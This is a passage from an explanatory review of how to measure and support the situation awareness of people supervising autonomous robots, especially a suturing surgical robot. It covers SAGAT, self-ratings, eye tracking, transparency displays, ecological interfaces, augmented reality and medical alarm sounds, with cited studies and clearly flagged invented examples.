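The researchers also need to know the correct answers. For the next stitch, they can let a copy of the simulation continue without the surgeon and see where the needle lands. Other answers depend on definitions. At a 1993 conference (proceedings published as Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*), the air traffic control specialist Lloyd Hitchcock questioned scoring people against the experimenter's own picture of the world. He pointed out that even altitude can mean height above the ground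 or above the sea. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly answers "paused" may still be wrong about whether a paused needle follows the tissue.

#### What the evidence for SAGAT is worth

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, counted how often researchers using SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. They did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used the method as she intended. In some of the others, researchers asked questions only at the end, combined all the answers into one score, or froze the task only once or twice.

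These figures are encouraging, but they rest on the assumption that the theory was right each time, because a study that correctly found no difference would count against SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also notes that all its evidence for SAGAT's validity came from reviews by Endsley, who invented the method.

Critics have worried that SAGAT's freezes interrupt people and that its questions mostly test memory. Endsley found no harm to performance in any of the 11 studies that checked for it, and no link between SAGAT scores and working memory. But SAGAT is largely confined to simulators, because researchers can't pause a real surgery and blank the surgeon's screen.

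#### Adapting the questions for a supervisor

A driver and someone supervising a self-driving vehicle need to know different things. *Evaluation of a Human-Robot Interface* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) outlines a way to assess displays for supervisors of robotic vehicles, and *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces* (2005) describes how the method developed. The researchers wrote scenarios and SAGAT questions for people supervising an autonomous vehicle on the road. They refined the method in two experiments, then tested its sensitivity in a third on a display they had built.

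A surgical manufacturer would do well to follow the same order, checking that its questions are hard enough before it uses the scores to choose a display. If the questions are too easy, everyone scores well and a poor display looks as good as a better one.

### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the screens stay visible. The researcher tells the participant that a question is waiting, asks it when she is ready, and records how long she takes to answer and whether her answer is correct. A supervisor doesn't need to memorise everything if she knows where to find it. A surgeon who can say within a second how old the robot's last measurement is has good access to that fact, even if she had to glance at the panel.

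A SPAM question such as "Is the needle still on the line?" prompts the surgeon to check something she might otherwise have missed. She can also put off answering until the work gets easier, so her score may not reflect the hardest moments. In Endsley's review, SPAM detected the expected differences only 64 per cent of the time, and it harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that tested for these effects.

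### Asking people to rate themselves

The most common self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In its short form, the participant finishes the task and then rates three things from 1 to 7: the demands of the situation, her supply of attention and her understanding. The score combines them:

*awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)*

A surgeon who rates her understanding 6, the demands on her 2 and her attention 5 scores 9 (6 − 2 + 5), even if the robot has been aiming at an old position throughout, because she can't lower her ratings for something she never noticed.

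SART, a self-rating questionnaire, is easy to administer and does not interrupt anyone, but most studies found no significant correlation between its scores and scores on direct questions about the situation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. People may also rate their awareness more generously when they succeed.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) pairs the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) with a standard workload questionnaire to study people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles. Any relationship between the two scores will be hard to interpret, because SART already includes demand, so the relationship could reflect that overlap as well as a real link between workload and awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation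 awareness and workload*, found such a link when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, with awareness falling by about 20 per cent as workload rose.

### Tracking the eyes

An eye tracker records where a person looks. Researchers divide the screen into regions and measure how often and for how long the person looks at each one. Eye tracking works continuously and doesn't require the person to answer questions, so it could in principle be used during real operations, although changing light makes the recordings less reliable.

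Eye movements are mostly evidence of perception, level 1. The surgeon who noticed the drifting needle promptly but took 4 seconds to understand it might have had the same eye movements as her more alert colleague. At least one eye measure correlated significantly with the answers in only four of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant. Some researchers who found no correlation still reported that eye movements predicted performance better than the questions did, so eye tracking may measure something useful that the questions don't.

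Eye tracking also doesn't show why someone looked away. To find out, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, had twelve participants watch eight minutes of recorded video of two robots at once, with three camera views of each. Some saw robots working in a kitchen or living room, and others saw them searching a hallway for a missing person. The software then replayed selected shifts of gaze, and participants explained why they had moved from one view to another. A language model looked for patterns in their explanations and suggested reasons for further shifts, and participants could correct these suggestions.

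Participants tended to switch to the other robot when it was handling something precisely or carrying out a purposeful action. When it was driving around or idle, they switched less often than the duration of those activities would predict. One participant got bored when a robot became stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to find a new object. This loss of attention is worrying in a supervisor, because a stuck robot may be the one that needs help.

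People watching the same type of scene agreed fairly well about which actions drew their gaze (0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1), but agreement across all 12 participants was only 0.24. The differences may not reflect stable personal habits, since everyone saw a different combination of videos and had to talk aloud to the robots. Several participants doubted their own explanations, and one could not tell whether the replay had helped or "makes me fake remember". Zhou and colleagues measured attention and people's accounts of it, so the study cannot show whether participants understood what the robots were doing.

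### Planting a fault

The most direct test is to make the robot go wrong and see whether the supervisor stops it in time. This measures the proportion of faults that supervisors catch, which is required for a safety case, but it is less good at explaining why a supervisor failed. For example, if a surgical robot's needle drifts into a blood vessel, the supervising surgeon may have missed the drift, misunderstood it or pressed the wrong pedal. A surgeon who stops the needle in time may also have paused it for another reason.

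Participants also start to expect faults after facing a few. *Situation awareness scenarios and secondary tasks measuring driver performance and safety margins* describes a partial solution from driving research, which is to use latent hazards. These deserve a driver's attention but never develop far enough to require a response. In the bowel simulation, the assistant's grip could slip slightly and recover, and the researchers could check whether the surgeon glanced at it or moved her foot towards the pedal.

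### Measures used in surgery

Surgical researchers often rely on trained observers instead. One of their tools, the Interpersonal and Cognitive Assessment for Robotic Surgery (ICARS), rates non-technical skills, including situation awareness. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, ICARS covers the key aspects of awareness, and there is moderate evidence that its items are consistent with one another. This limited validation does not establish that a surgeon with a high rating knows more about what is happening.

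Observers find awareness particularly hard to judge. With some similar tools, they agreed less about it than about other skills, probably because so much of it is invisible. They would have even less to observe when a surgeon silently watches a robot sew.

The other clinical evidence is limited. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* assessed several clinical versions of SAGAT and graded much of the evidence very low in quality. Barkana and Açık (2014), in *Improvement of design of a surgical interface using an eye tracking device*, combined eye tracking with an 11-statement self-rating in a simulated operation to freeze a kidney tumour. The awareness scores were high, but they came from six clinicians judging themselves.

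Nobody appears to have validated any of these tools for surgeons supervising autonomous robots. A manufacturer would probably have to develop its own questions, as Scholtz and her colleagues did for vehicles.

### Whether awareness explains anything

Some researchers object to the concept itself. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that it invites circular reasoning. For example, someone might say that the surgeon failed to stop the needle because she had lost situation awareness, then cite that failure as proof that she had lost it. Flach accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon that needs explaining, but called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when it is used as a cause.

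A safety tester who finds "loss of awareness" therefore still has to say what the surgeon did not know and what about the display or the task kept her from knowing it. SAGAT can avoid this circular reasoning because it records what she believes before anyone knows the outcome, which is evidence that accident investigators rarely have. If she says during a freeze that the next stitch will land on the line when it won't, the test has recorded her mistake whether or not she later stops the needle.

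In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader attack on folk models, which are everyday explanations that people treat as science. Their main example was complacency, but critics and defenders alike have applied the argument to situation awareness. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking it into measurable parts, are impossible to disprove, and are too easily applied to situations they were never meant for. They proposed paying less attention to states of mind and more to how people perform.

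Measuring only how quickly surgeons stop the needle and how often they succeed would establish a catch rate. But if that rate were 40 per cent, the manufacturer would have little idea whether to improve the alarm, the status panel or the training.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports the concept. They argued that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, that it is distinct from performance, and that claims about it can be disproved. Wickens (2008) acknowledged in a separate review, *Situation Awareness*, that the measurement of awareness was still controversial.

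The nuclear simulator study described earlier partly supports both sides. The crews' awareness rose where theory predicted it would fall, which shows that the prediction could be disproved. But Wickens and his colleagues then disputed the questions used to measure awareness. They had good reasons, but the critics have a point as long as researchers can dispute the measure after seeing the result. Agreeing on the questions beforehand would help.

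#### Whose awareness it is

A third group of critics would keep the concept of situation awareness but apply it to the whole system of people and tools rather than to individuals. Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue in *Broken components versus broken systems* that when awareness is lost, the system loses it, not one person. They study exchanges between people and equipment, and map who has access to which information at each moment.

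Salmon and colleagues' main example is a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, in which a truck hit a passenger train and 11 passengers died. Investigators concluded that the truck driver had not responded to the warning lights in time, for reasons they could not determine. Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Salmon and colleagues found that news of earlier near misses had not spread, that the risk assessment had not raised enough concern, that money for upgrades was short, and that features of the site hid the approaching train.

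This account is much more useful than "the driver lost awareness", but the theory behind it is less convincing. Salmon and colleagues claim to escape circularity by saying that the system loses awareness. They argue that awareness is emergent, meaning that it arises from the way the system's parts interact, because it cannot be reduced to individual minds. That seems to move the label from the driver to the system without explaining any more. The broken links explain the accident, and an investigator could find them without deciding who or what is aware.

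Endsley's 2015 reply to her critics lists seven fallacies about situation awareness. One is that her three levels must occur in strict order. In her theory, someone with a good mental model can often understand or predict a situation before perceiving every part of it. Another is that awareness is held entirely in working memory. Her reply addresses misreadings of her theory, but it does little to stop investigators from using "loss of awareness" to blame the person closest to an accident.

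Testers can apply the system view without accepting all of its theory. They should test the whole surgical team with its real equipment, and give some of the vital information to someone other than the surgeon. If only the assistant can see the bowel slipping, for example, they can check whether the surgeon learns of it before her next stitch. Following Endsley's view, they would freeze the same simulation and ask the surgeon and the assistant what each expects to happen.

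### How well measured awareness predicts performance

Endsley's 2021 review reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that these averages were too high because Endsley had included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Endsley's reason for doing this was that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance.

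The point about awareness is reasonable, but statistical significance is a bad test of relevance. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even nearly significant. Excluding results weaker than that means the average is bound to be fairly high. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 correlations, 124 of which would be excluded by this filter. With all of them included, the average was 0.29.

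Bakdash (2021) then led a broader meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, and individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone with above-average awareness has a 58 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) combined 87 studies and described the relationship as moderate.

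The true relationship may be stronger in some tasks than these averages suggest. A total score mixes vital questions with minor ones, so a surgeon can score well despite missing the most important question. The relationship may also be curved, in which case an ordinary correlation can understate it. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found a curved relationship between teams' awareness and their performance.

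A manufacturer can't infer from a good SAGAT score that surgeons will catch 90 per cent of faults. It would do better to use SAGAT's questions early in development, to choose between displays and find out what surgeons misunderstand, and then plant faults in the finished system and measure what share the surgeons catch.

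## Visual displays of the robot's state, reasons and next actions

In the invented test of two displays, all ten surgeons using display A knew that the robot was aiming from an old measurement, but only three could predict which way the next stitch would miss. Drawing the predicted stitch on the screen may well fix this, but experiments on similar displays have had some surprising results. In one, people who could see a machine's reasoning caught no more of its mistakes. In another, people wearing augmented-reality glasses spent much of their time looking at the graphics instead of the room.

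### A layer for each level of awareness

A supervisor needs to see a robot's state and mode to perceive what it is doing. To comprehend its actions, she needs to know the robot's reasons for them and when those reasons apply. To project what it will do next, she needs to see its planned path and have some idea of how wrong the plan could be.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned this into a design model, based on Endsley's three levels, for people working with robots and software agents. Agent transparency is how far an interface shows three layers of information about a robot: first its current actions and plans, then its reasoning, then its projected outcomes and their uncertainty. For the suturing robot, the layers might look like this.

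| Layer | What the display shows | What the surgeon should be able to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current actions and plans | The mode, written next to the needle; a dot where the robot is aiming; the remaining stitches as faint marks on the bowel | The robot is sewing stitch 11 and aiming at this point |
| 2. Reasoning and limits | A solid line along the cut edge where the camera can see it, and a dashed line where it cannot; the age of the last measurement; the cause, if the software can identify it | Blood is hiding the edge, so the robot is using a position it measured 3 seconds ago |
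| 3. Projection and uncertainty | The path of the next stitch, drawn as a band that widens as the measurement ages; what the robot will do if it loses the edge completely | The stitch could miss the line by 3 mm or more, and the robot will not stop by itself |

The second layer, the robot's reasons, is the hardest to build. The display can give blood as the cause only if the software can recognise blood, and a robot that learned from demonstrations may have no reason that a short label could express.

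All three layers describe the robot, but the surgeon also needs to know about the patient. Even a perfectly transparent robot would not show her a bleeding vessel that its camera had missed. Her awareness also depends on her experience and attention. She might predict the bad stitch from the second layer alone if she is experienced, or miss it with all three displayed if she is distracted.

### Whether transparency helps people catch errors

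Most experiments on transparency use military simulations in which a person directs unmanned vehicles with advice from software. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), the software proposed a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight. They performed better as transparency increased, without responding more slowly or reporting a higher workload.

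Doing well on this task means accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones, but only rejecting wrong plans resembles catching a robot's error. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment that measured the two separately. In it, 131 students each judged 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission. The software recommended one of two vehicles and was wrong a quarter of the time. With low transparency, students saw how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. With high transparency, they also saw graphs of the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain, and how much it had adjusted each score. Students could therefore spot an error by noticing that a condition on the map was missing from the graphs.

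With high transparency, the students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and rated their workload lower. But they rejected wrong advice no more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general. If a surgical display had the same effects, it would help the surgeon approve good stitches quickly but not catch more bad ones.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), higher transparency did not make decisions more accurate, and participants checked the automation less. The researchers considered this a benefit because it saved time, but for a supervisor it could be the start of complacency. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second limits. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not make up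 for the harm done by the shorter limit, which was still more than twice the 5 seconds available to the surgeon with a drifting needle.

#### Experiments with professionals

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In two, the displays showed what small automatic devices such as controllers and interlocks were doing to individual parts of the plant, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the crews showed no such benefit.

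A suturing robot resembles the procedure automation in the third experiment, but it also contains small automatic functions like those in the first two. The robot imagined earlier, for example, reached a little further for each stitch until its arm ran out of room. A simple gauge of how far the arm had stretched would have revealed the problem, and the nuclear results suggest that this kind of display is more likely to help than a general account of the robot's reasoning.

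Studies of ship navigation are more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload, and concludes that transparency is an important condition for safe supervision.

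Reviewers disagree about the evidence. The thesis includes a review of 17 experiments, which found a general trend towards better awareness and performance, though results varied with the task and the type of agent. Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that performance improved consistently across their own studies. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since ten studies with differing results may be too few to reveal one. With the evidence this uncertain, a manufacturer can't cite the literature in place of testing its own display.

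#### The Army aviators

A recent experiment appears to show that transparency does harm, though its figures are less clear than its conclusion. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop simulator. Software estimated their workload and could take over some tasks when it rose too high. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act.

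Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommended hiding it by default. Their average scores on the awareness questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, do not fit the conclusion about awareness well. The table shows these scores averaged over the two methods of handing over tasks.

| Level of awareness | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
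| Perception | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection | 0.29 | 0.63 |

With the panel, the aviators' projection scores more than doubled and their comprehension scores fell somewhat. The difference in perception was not statistically significant. Their workload ratings barely differed. The conclusion about workload depends heavily on a multitasking score, which also seems better with the panel after accounting for the researchers' reversal of its scale.

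Most likely, the panel helped the aviators anticipate events but made it slightly harder to keep track of the overall picture. Even the gain in projection may not mean much for supervisors, because one of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with what the automation would do next.

### Ecological interface design

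Transparent displays add facts about the machine, whereas ecological interface design starts from the work and is meant to let people see the limits on what can safely happen without calculating them. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, following research on human reliability at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

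The approach is meant for unforeseen faults. Designers cannot write a message for a fault they haven't imagined, but the operator can see when such a fault pushes the system past a limit shown on the display. This would suit people who supervise reliable robots, whose few remaining faults are likely to be strange.

For the suturing surgeon, an ecological display might draw a shaded zone ahead of the needle, as long as the distance the needle would travel before she could stop it. In the earlier example, she needs 4 seconds and the needle drifts at 2 mm per second, so the zone would be 8 mm long. The vessel is 10 mm away, so the zone would touch it after 1 second of drift, the last moment she could start responding and still stop the needle in time. She would not have to know why the needle was drifting. However, the zone would be wrong if the robot had misjudged where the vessel was.

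#### One view in place of several

The best evidence for this approach in robotics comes from studies of driving, not surgery. A conventional interface for a remote robot shows the video in one window, the map in another, and the camera's direction on separate indicators. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, counted at least four viewpoints that the operator had to reconcile. If the camera was turned to the side, for example, an operator who drove forward might expect to move into the picture and instead see it slide sideways.

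Their alternative combined everything in one three-dimensional scene. The map lay flat, with obstacles raised from it, and a model of the robot stood at its current position. The live video appeared on a panel that swung around the model as the camera turned. The operator viewed the scene from slightly above and behind the robot.

| Task | Participants | Result with the combined view, compared with separate windows |
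|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32 | 15% faster; 87% fewer collisions |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 51% faster; 93% fewer collisions |
| Explore an unknown room, simulated | 60 | 9 of 30 people failed to finish, compared with 17 of 30; those who finished were 34% faster, with 66% fewer collisions |
| Search a maze with a movable camera, simulated | 88 | 37% faster; 91% fewer collisions |
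| Search a cave, simulated | 18 | 19% more places identified; 44% fewer collisions |
| Search a real building | 18 | No significant difference in total time or objects found; 10% less time to identify each object |

The combined view also helped when the robot's visible response lagged behind the operator's command. In a test with 18 people, participants finished a maze about as quickly using the combined view with a half-second delay as they did using separate windows with no delay. Surgeons who supervise a robot over a slow connection might benefit in the same way.

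These are large effects, but Nielsen and colleagues measured driving and inferred awareness from it. Operators in the unknown room kept the robot an average of 0.85 m from obstacles with the combined view and 0.74 m with separate windows. This suggests that they knew better where the obstacles were, but they may simply have found the robot easier to steer. Nobody in these experiments supervised an autonomous robot, although in some of them a safeguard kept the robot from hitting things. The scene also relied on a map of fixed walls, whereas bowel moves with every breath.

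For a surgeon, a camera image with a status panel beside it is the equivalent of separate windows. If the display drew the planned stitches on the image, she would not have to match a number on the panel to a place on the tissue.

### Augmented reality compared with a phone

Augmented reality places computer graphics over a person's view of the real world. A supervisor wearing augmented-reality glasses could see a robot's planned path on the floor without looking down at a screen. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* tested whether such displays improve awareness in a search-and-rescue exercise with a four-legged robot.

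The researchers filled a room of about 9 by 7 metres with tables, chairs and boxes that blocked much of the view. The robot went ahead to find stations where someone needed help, and the participant followed and did a word puzzle at each one. All 30 participants wore augmented-reality glasses, so that everyone had the same restricted side vision. For half of them, the glasses showed a red ball above the robot, visible even through obstacles, and red arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 metres of its path. This group also saw a blue line to the next station and a small map in the corner of their view. The other half got the same information from a map on a phone.

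The exercise stopped three times for questions about perception, comprehension and projection, in that order.

| What was happening | Questions about the surroundings | Questions about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A toy car shot out from behind a table as the robot approached | Which way was the car going? Was it heading for your path? Would it pass in front of you or behind? | Where was the robot relative to you? Was it getting closer? Could it hit you if you stood still? |
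| The participant was nearing an obstacle at head height while the robot was out of sight | Was there an obstacle ahead? Did your route go under it? Would you have to duck? | Was the robot in the other half of the room? Which of you was closer to the next station? Where would it go next? |
| A person walked in looking at a phone, with the robot close by | Was someone coming in? What were they doing? What would they reach first? | Which way was the robot moving? Was it heading for an area with active markers? Where would it go next? |

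The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but not understand it or predict its movements. The clearest difference came at the first stop, where 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

Eye tracking suggests why. People with phones spent 65 per cent of their looking time on the phone, while people with glasses spent only 35 per cent on the small map. But the glasses wearers spent another 28 per cent on the graphics placed around the room, even though the researchers had dimmed the graphics and kept the paths still to avoid attracting attention. Both groups spent almost the same share of time, about 30 per cent, looking at the room itself.

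People with glasses were also slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5), although the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, it is a problem, because a supervisor who feels more aware but isn't sees less reason to check.

With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. At the second stop, people were asked an easy question about the robot's position, and at the third they could hear the robot nearby, so the glasses were unlikely to help much at either. Both groups could see the robot's planned path, so the experiment didn't test whether supervisors need to see it. It only found no advantage in drawing the path on the floor instead of on a map.

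The researchers recommended using fewer graphics, such as a signpost at each turning instead of a continuous line. They also suspected that people would need to look at the graphics less with practice, but they tested neither idea.

A surgeon at a console already looks at a screen, so she would gain less from graphics in her line of sight, but she would run much the same risk of missing something near them. For example, she could fix her gaze on a bright line marking the next stitch and not notice blood gathering a centimetre away.

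### How a display can hide a problem

Clutter depends on how information is laid out as well as how much there is. In another of the maze experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, 24 people drove a simulated robot using the map, the video or both. When the map and video were in separate windows, people were slower with both than with the map alone, probably because the video drew their attention without helping them navigate. When the two were combined in one view, adding the video did not slow them down. Designers could check a surgical panel for clutter by removing one item at a time and seeing whether surgeons do better without it.

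A display can easily hide a change of mode by accident. If a surgical robot switches from live tracking to stored data and the panel changes from "suturing" to "suturing (stored)", the surgeon may not see the extra word because she is watching the needle, and the robot's movements look the same as before. The change would be harder to miss if the display showed it near the needle, for example by turning the planned path from a solid line to a dashed one. A sound could also alert her while she keeps her eyes on the tissue.

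#### Predictions without uncertainty

When a robot stitching bowel shows its planned path as a sharp line, the line looks equally reliable whether the robot measured the tissue just now or some time ago. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh measurement is accurate to 0.5 mm and that the bowel can shift by 1 mm per second while blood hides it. After 3 seconds, the stitch could land up to 3.5 mm from the line. A surgeon who trusted the line would be worse off than one who had no prediction and so kept watching the tissue. A band that widened from 0.5 mm to 3.5 mm on either side of the line would show her the growing uncertainty.

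A single confidence value is a weaker way of showing uncertainty. In the 2024 experiment with students, about half also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 per cent. They accepted less of the "somewhat" confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, and overall did no better than the students who never saw the confidence levels.

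This is partly because most of the "somewhat" confident advice was correct. The two ratings were equally common, so a student who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time, while one who rejected all the "somewhat" confident advice would have been right only 65 per cent of the time. The ratings could help only students who checked low-rated advice more carefully, and they apparently did not check well enough to benefit.

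Confidence ratings worked better in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could make better decisions simply by doing the opposite whenever confidence was low.

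The suturing robot's drop from 95 to 70 per cent is more like the students' case. The stitch will probably still be good, so the drop is a reason for the surgeon to look at it rather than reject it. The display should help her by marking which part of the edge the robot can't see. She also has an easier option than the students did, because she can pause the robot for a few seconds and clear the blood.

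### Instruments outside the surgeon's view

Some surgical consoles, including da Vinci models, already use a simple display of this kind. When an instrument moves out of the camera image, a marker at the edge of the screen shows which instrument it is and where it left the view. The camera shows only a small part of the abdomen, so an instrument outside the picture can press on or tear tissue without the surgeon seeing it.

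The marker supports perception by showing where an instrument left the surgeon's view. It does not show whether the instrument is touching anything, which she would need to know for comprehension, or what it would hit if it moved, which she would need to know for projection. These gaps are tolerable when she steers the robot, because she decides when the instrument moves. If a robot moved instruments by itself, one could travel some distance out of sight, and the marker could become misleading within seconds.

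There appears to be no published test of whether these markers improve surgeons' awareness. The nearest evidence comes from the augmented-reality experiment, in which an icon at the edge of the view pointed towards the robot whenever it was out of sight. People with the glasses located the robot better at the first stop, but they also had the red ball and the arrows, so the icon's own contribution is unknown.

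A surgical test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could switch the marker on for half of the surgeons and freeze a simulated operation while one instrument was out of view. They would then ask which instrument was missing, whether it was holding or pressing on anything, and what it would hit if it moved 2 cm towards the centre of the image. They should also ask about something in the middle of the image, such as fresh bleeding, to find out whether the marker had drawn attention away from it.

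## Alarms, speech and continuous sound

A surgeon can listen while she watches the needle, so a change in a sound could alert her that the robot's last measurement of the cut edge is getting old. She wouldn't have to look away from the tissue, and the display wouldn't need another mark on an already crowded image.

Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, compared sight and hearing as ways for anaesthetists to follow a patient's condition. People can hear a sound from anywhere in the room as the patient's condition changes, and they can't easily shut it out. They can turn away from a screen, and they have to remember to check it. But a sound is gone as soon as it ends, so people can't go back to it, and they can follow fewer values by ear than by eye.

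The supervisor's colleagues also hear the interface's sounds. This could help in a robotic operating room, where the assistant at the table may not know what the robot is about to do. A short sound before each large arm movement would warn the assistant without anyone having to speak.

Operating rooms are already noisy, though. *Acoustic Biotopes, Listeners and Sound-Induced Action* reports that music can bring the level to 87 decibels or more, on top of the noise of suction pumps, ventilators and alarms. Surgeons also listen to their tools to check that a step has worked, and a new sound could mask these cues. Turning up the volume may not be necessary. According to *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, Schlesinger and colleagues found that when alarms were quieter than the background noise, clinicians identified them just as accurately and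 quickly, and did better on a second listening task.

How much a sound can do for awareness depends on its form. The examples here are invented.

| Form | Example in the bowel operation | What the surgeon could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alarm | A beep when the robot's confidence falls below 80 per cent | Something has crossed a limit (level 1) | She has to find out what and why |
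| Abstract tone | Three falling notes when the robot loses the cut edge | Which event has occurred (level 1), and its meaning if she remembers the code (level 2) | She has to learn the code |
| Auditory icon, a sound that resembles what it signals | The creak of a tightening rope when the thread is under strain | What kind of problem it is, with less to learn (levels 1 and 2) | Many robot faults have no natural sound |
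| Speech | "Edge hidden" or "Next stitch may miss" | Anything a few words can express, including a prediction (levels 1 to 3) | It takes time and competes with conversation |
| Sonification, a continuous sound that follows changing data | A tone that drops in pitch as the measurement ages | A value and its direction, which help her predict (levels 1 and 3) | It gives rough values and may annoy people |

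The forms overlap, because a threshold alarm can use a tone, an icon or a spoken phrase. The choice matters most when the surgeon has lost track of the robot, because a plain beep would not help her understand how the needle is moving.

### The alarm standard and its melodies

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, divides them into high, medium and low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. High-priority alarms have five fast pulses and medium-priority alarms have three slower ones (Shin, Grant and colleagues, 2025, *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*). A needle heading for a blood vessel would presumably call for a high-priority alarm. The standard is voluntary, but most manufacturers want to show that they follow it.

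The 2006 and 2012 versions also specified eight alarms, each with its own short melody, for problems such as low oxygen or a failing power supply. The melodies were supposed to suggest their meanings, with falling notes, for example, standing for falling oxygen. But Sanderson pointed out that nobody had systematically tested whether people could learn the melodies before the standard was published.

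The eight medical alarms were very hard to learn. They all had the same rhythm and pitch range and, in practice, the same tone quality, so listeners could tell them apart only by their tunes. In two studies of people who did not work in healthcare, participants still confused certain pairs after two training sessions, such as the temperature and heart alarms, which both rose in pitch.

A distinctive melody can be more dangerous than a plain beep. *Auditory Displays in Healthcare*, an article from the User Experience Professionals Association, explains that people who hear the same sound for every alarm turn round to see which one it is. If each alarm has its own sound, they may wrongly think they have recognised it and not look. A surgeon who mistook the "edge lost" alarm for "thread running low" would finish the stitch before responding.

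Many devices use one general alarm for everything, according to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025). Most alarms sound again after about a minute, so a clinician who hears the general alarm a second time can't tell whether the first problem is continuing or a new one has started.

#### Sounds that resemble the problem

The 2020 version of the standard recommends auditory icons instead of melodies. The heart alarm includes a heartbeat, the ventilation alarm a person breathing in and out, and the power alarm a motor that fails to start. Edworthy, McNeer and colleagues (2018) described in *Getting Better Hospital Alarm Sounds Into a Global Standard* how they developed these sounds and worked with the committees responsible. The committees ruled out speech, partly because a global standard would have had to favour particular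 languages, probably English, and partly because patients and visitors would understand every alarm.

The icons performed much better than the melodies. In *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified*, McNeer and colleagues (2018) divided 20 anaesthesia providers into two groups in a simulated intensive care unit. Those who heard icons identified 88 per cent of alarms correctly, compared with 43 per cent for those who heard the standard melodies, and took an average of 12 seconds instead of 15. People who heard the melodies were also more likely to report fatigue and a heavy workload.

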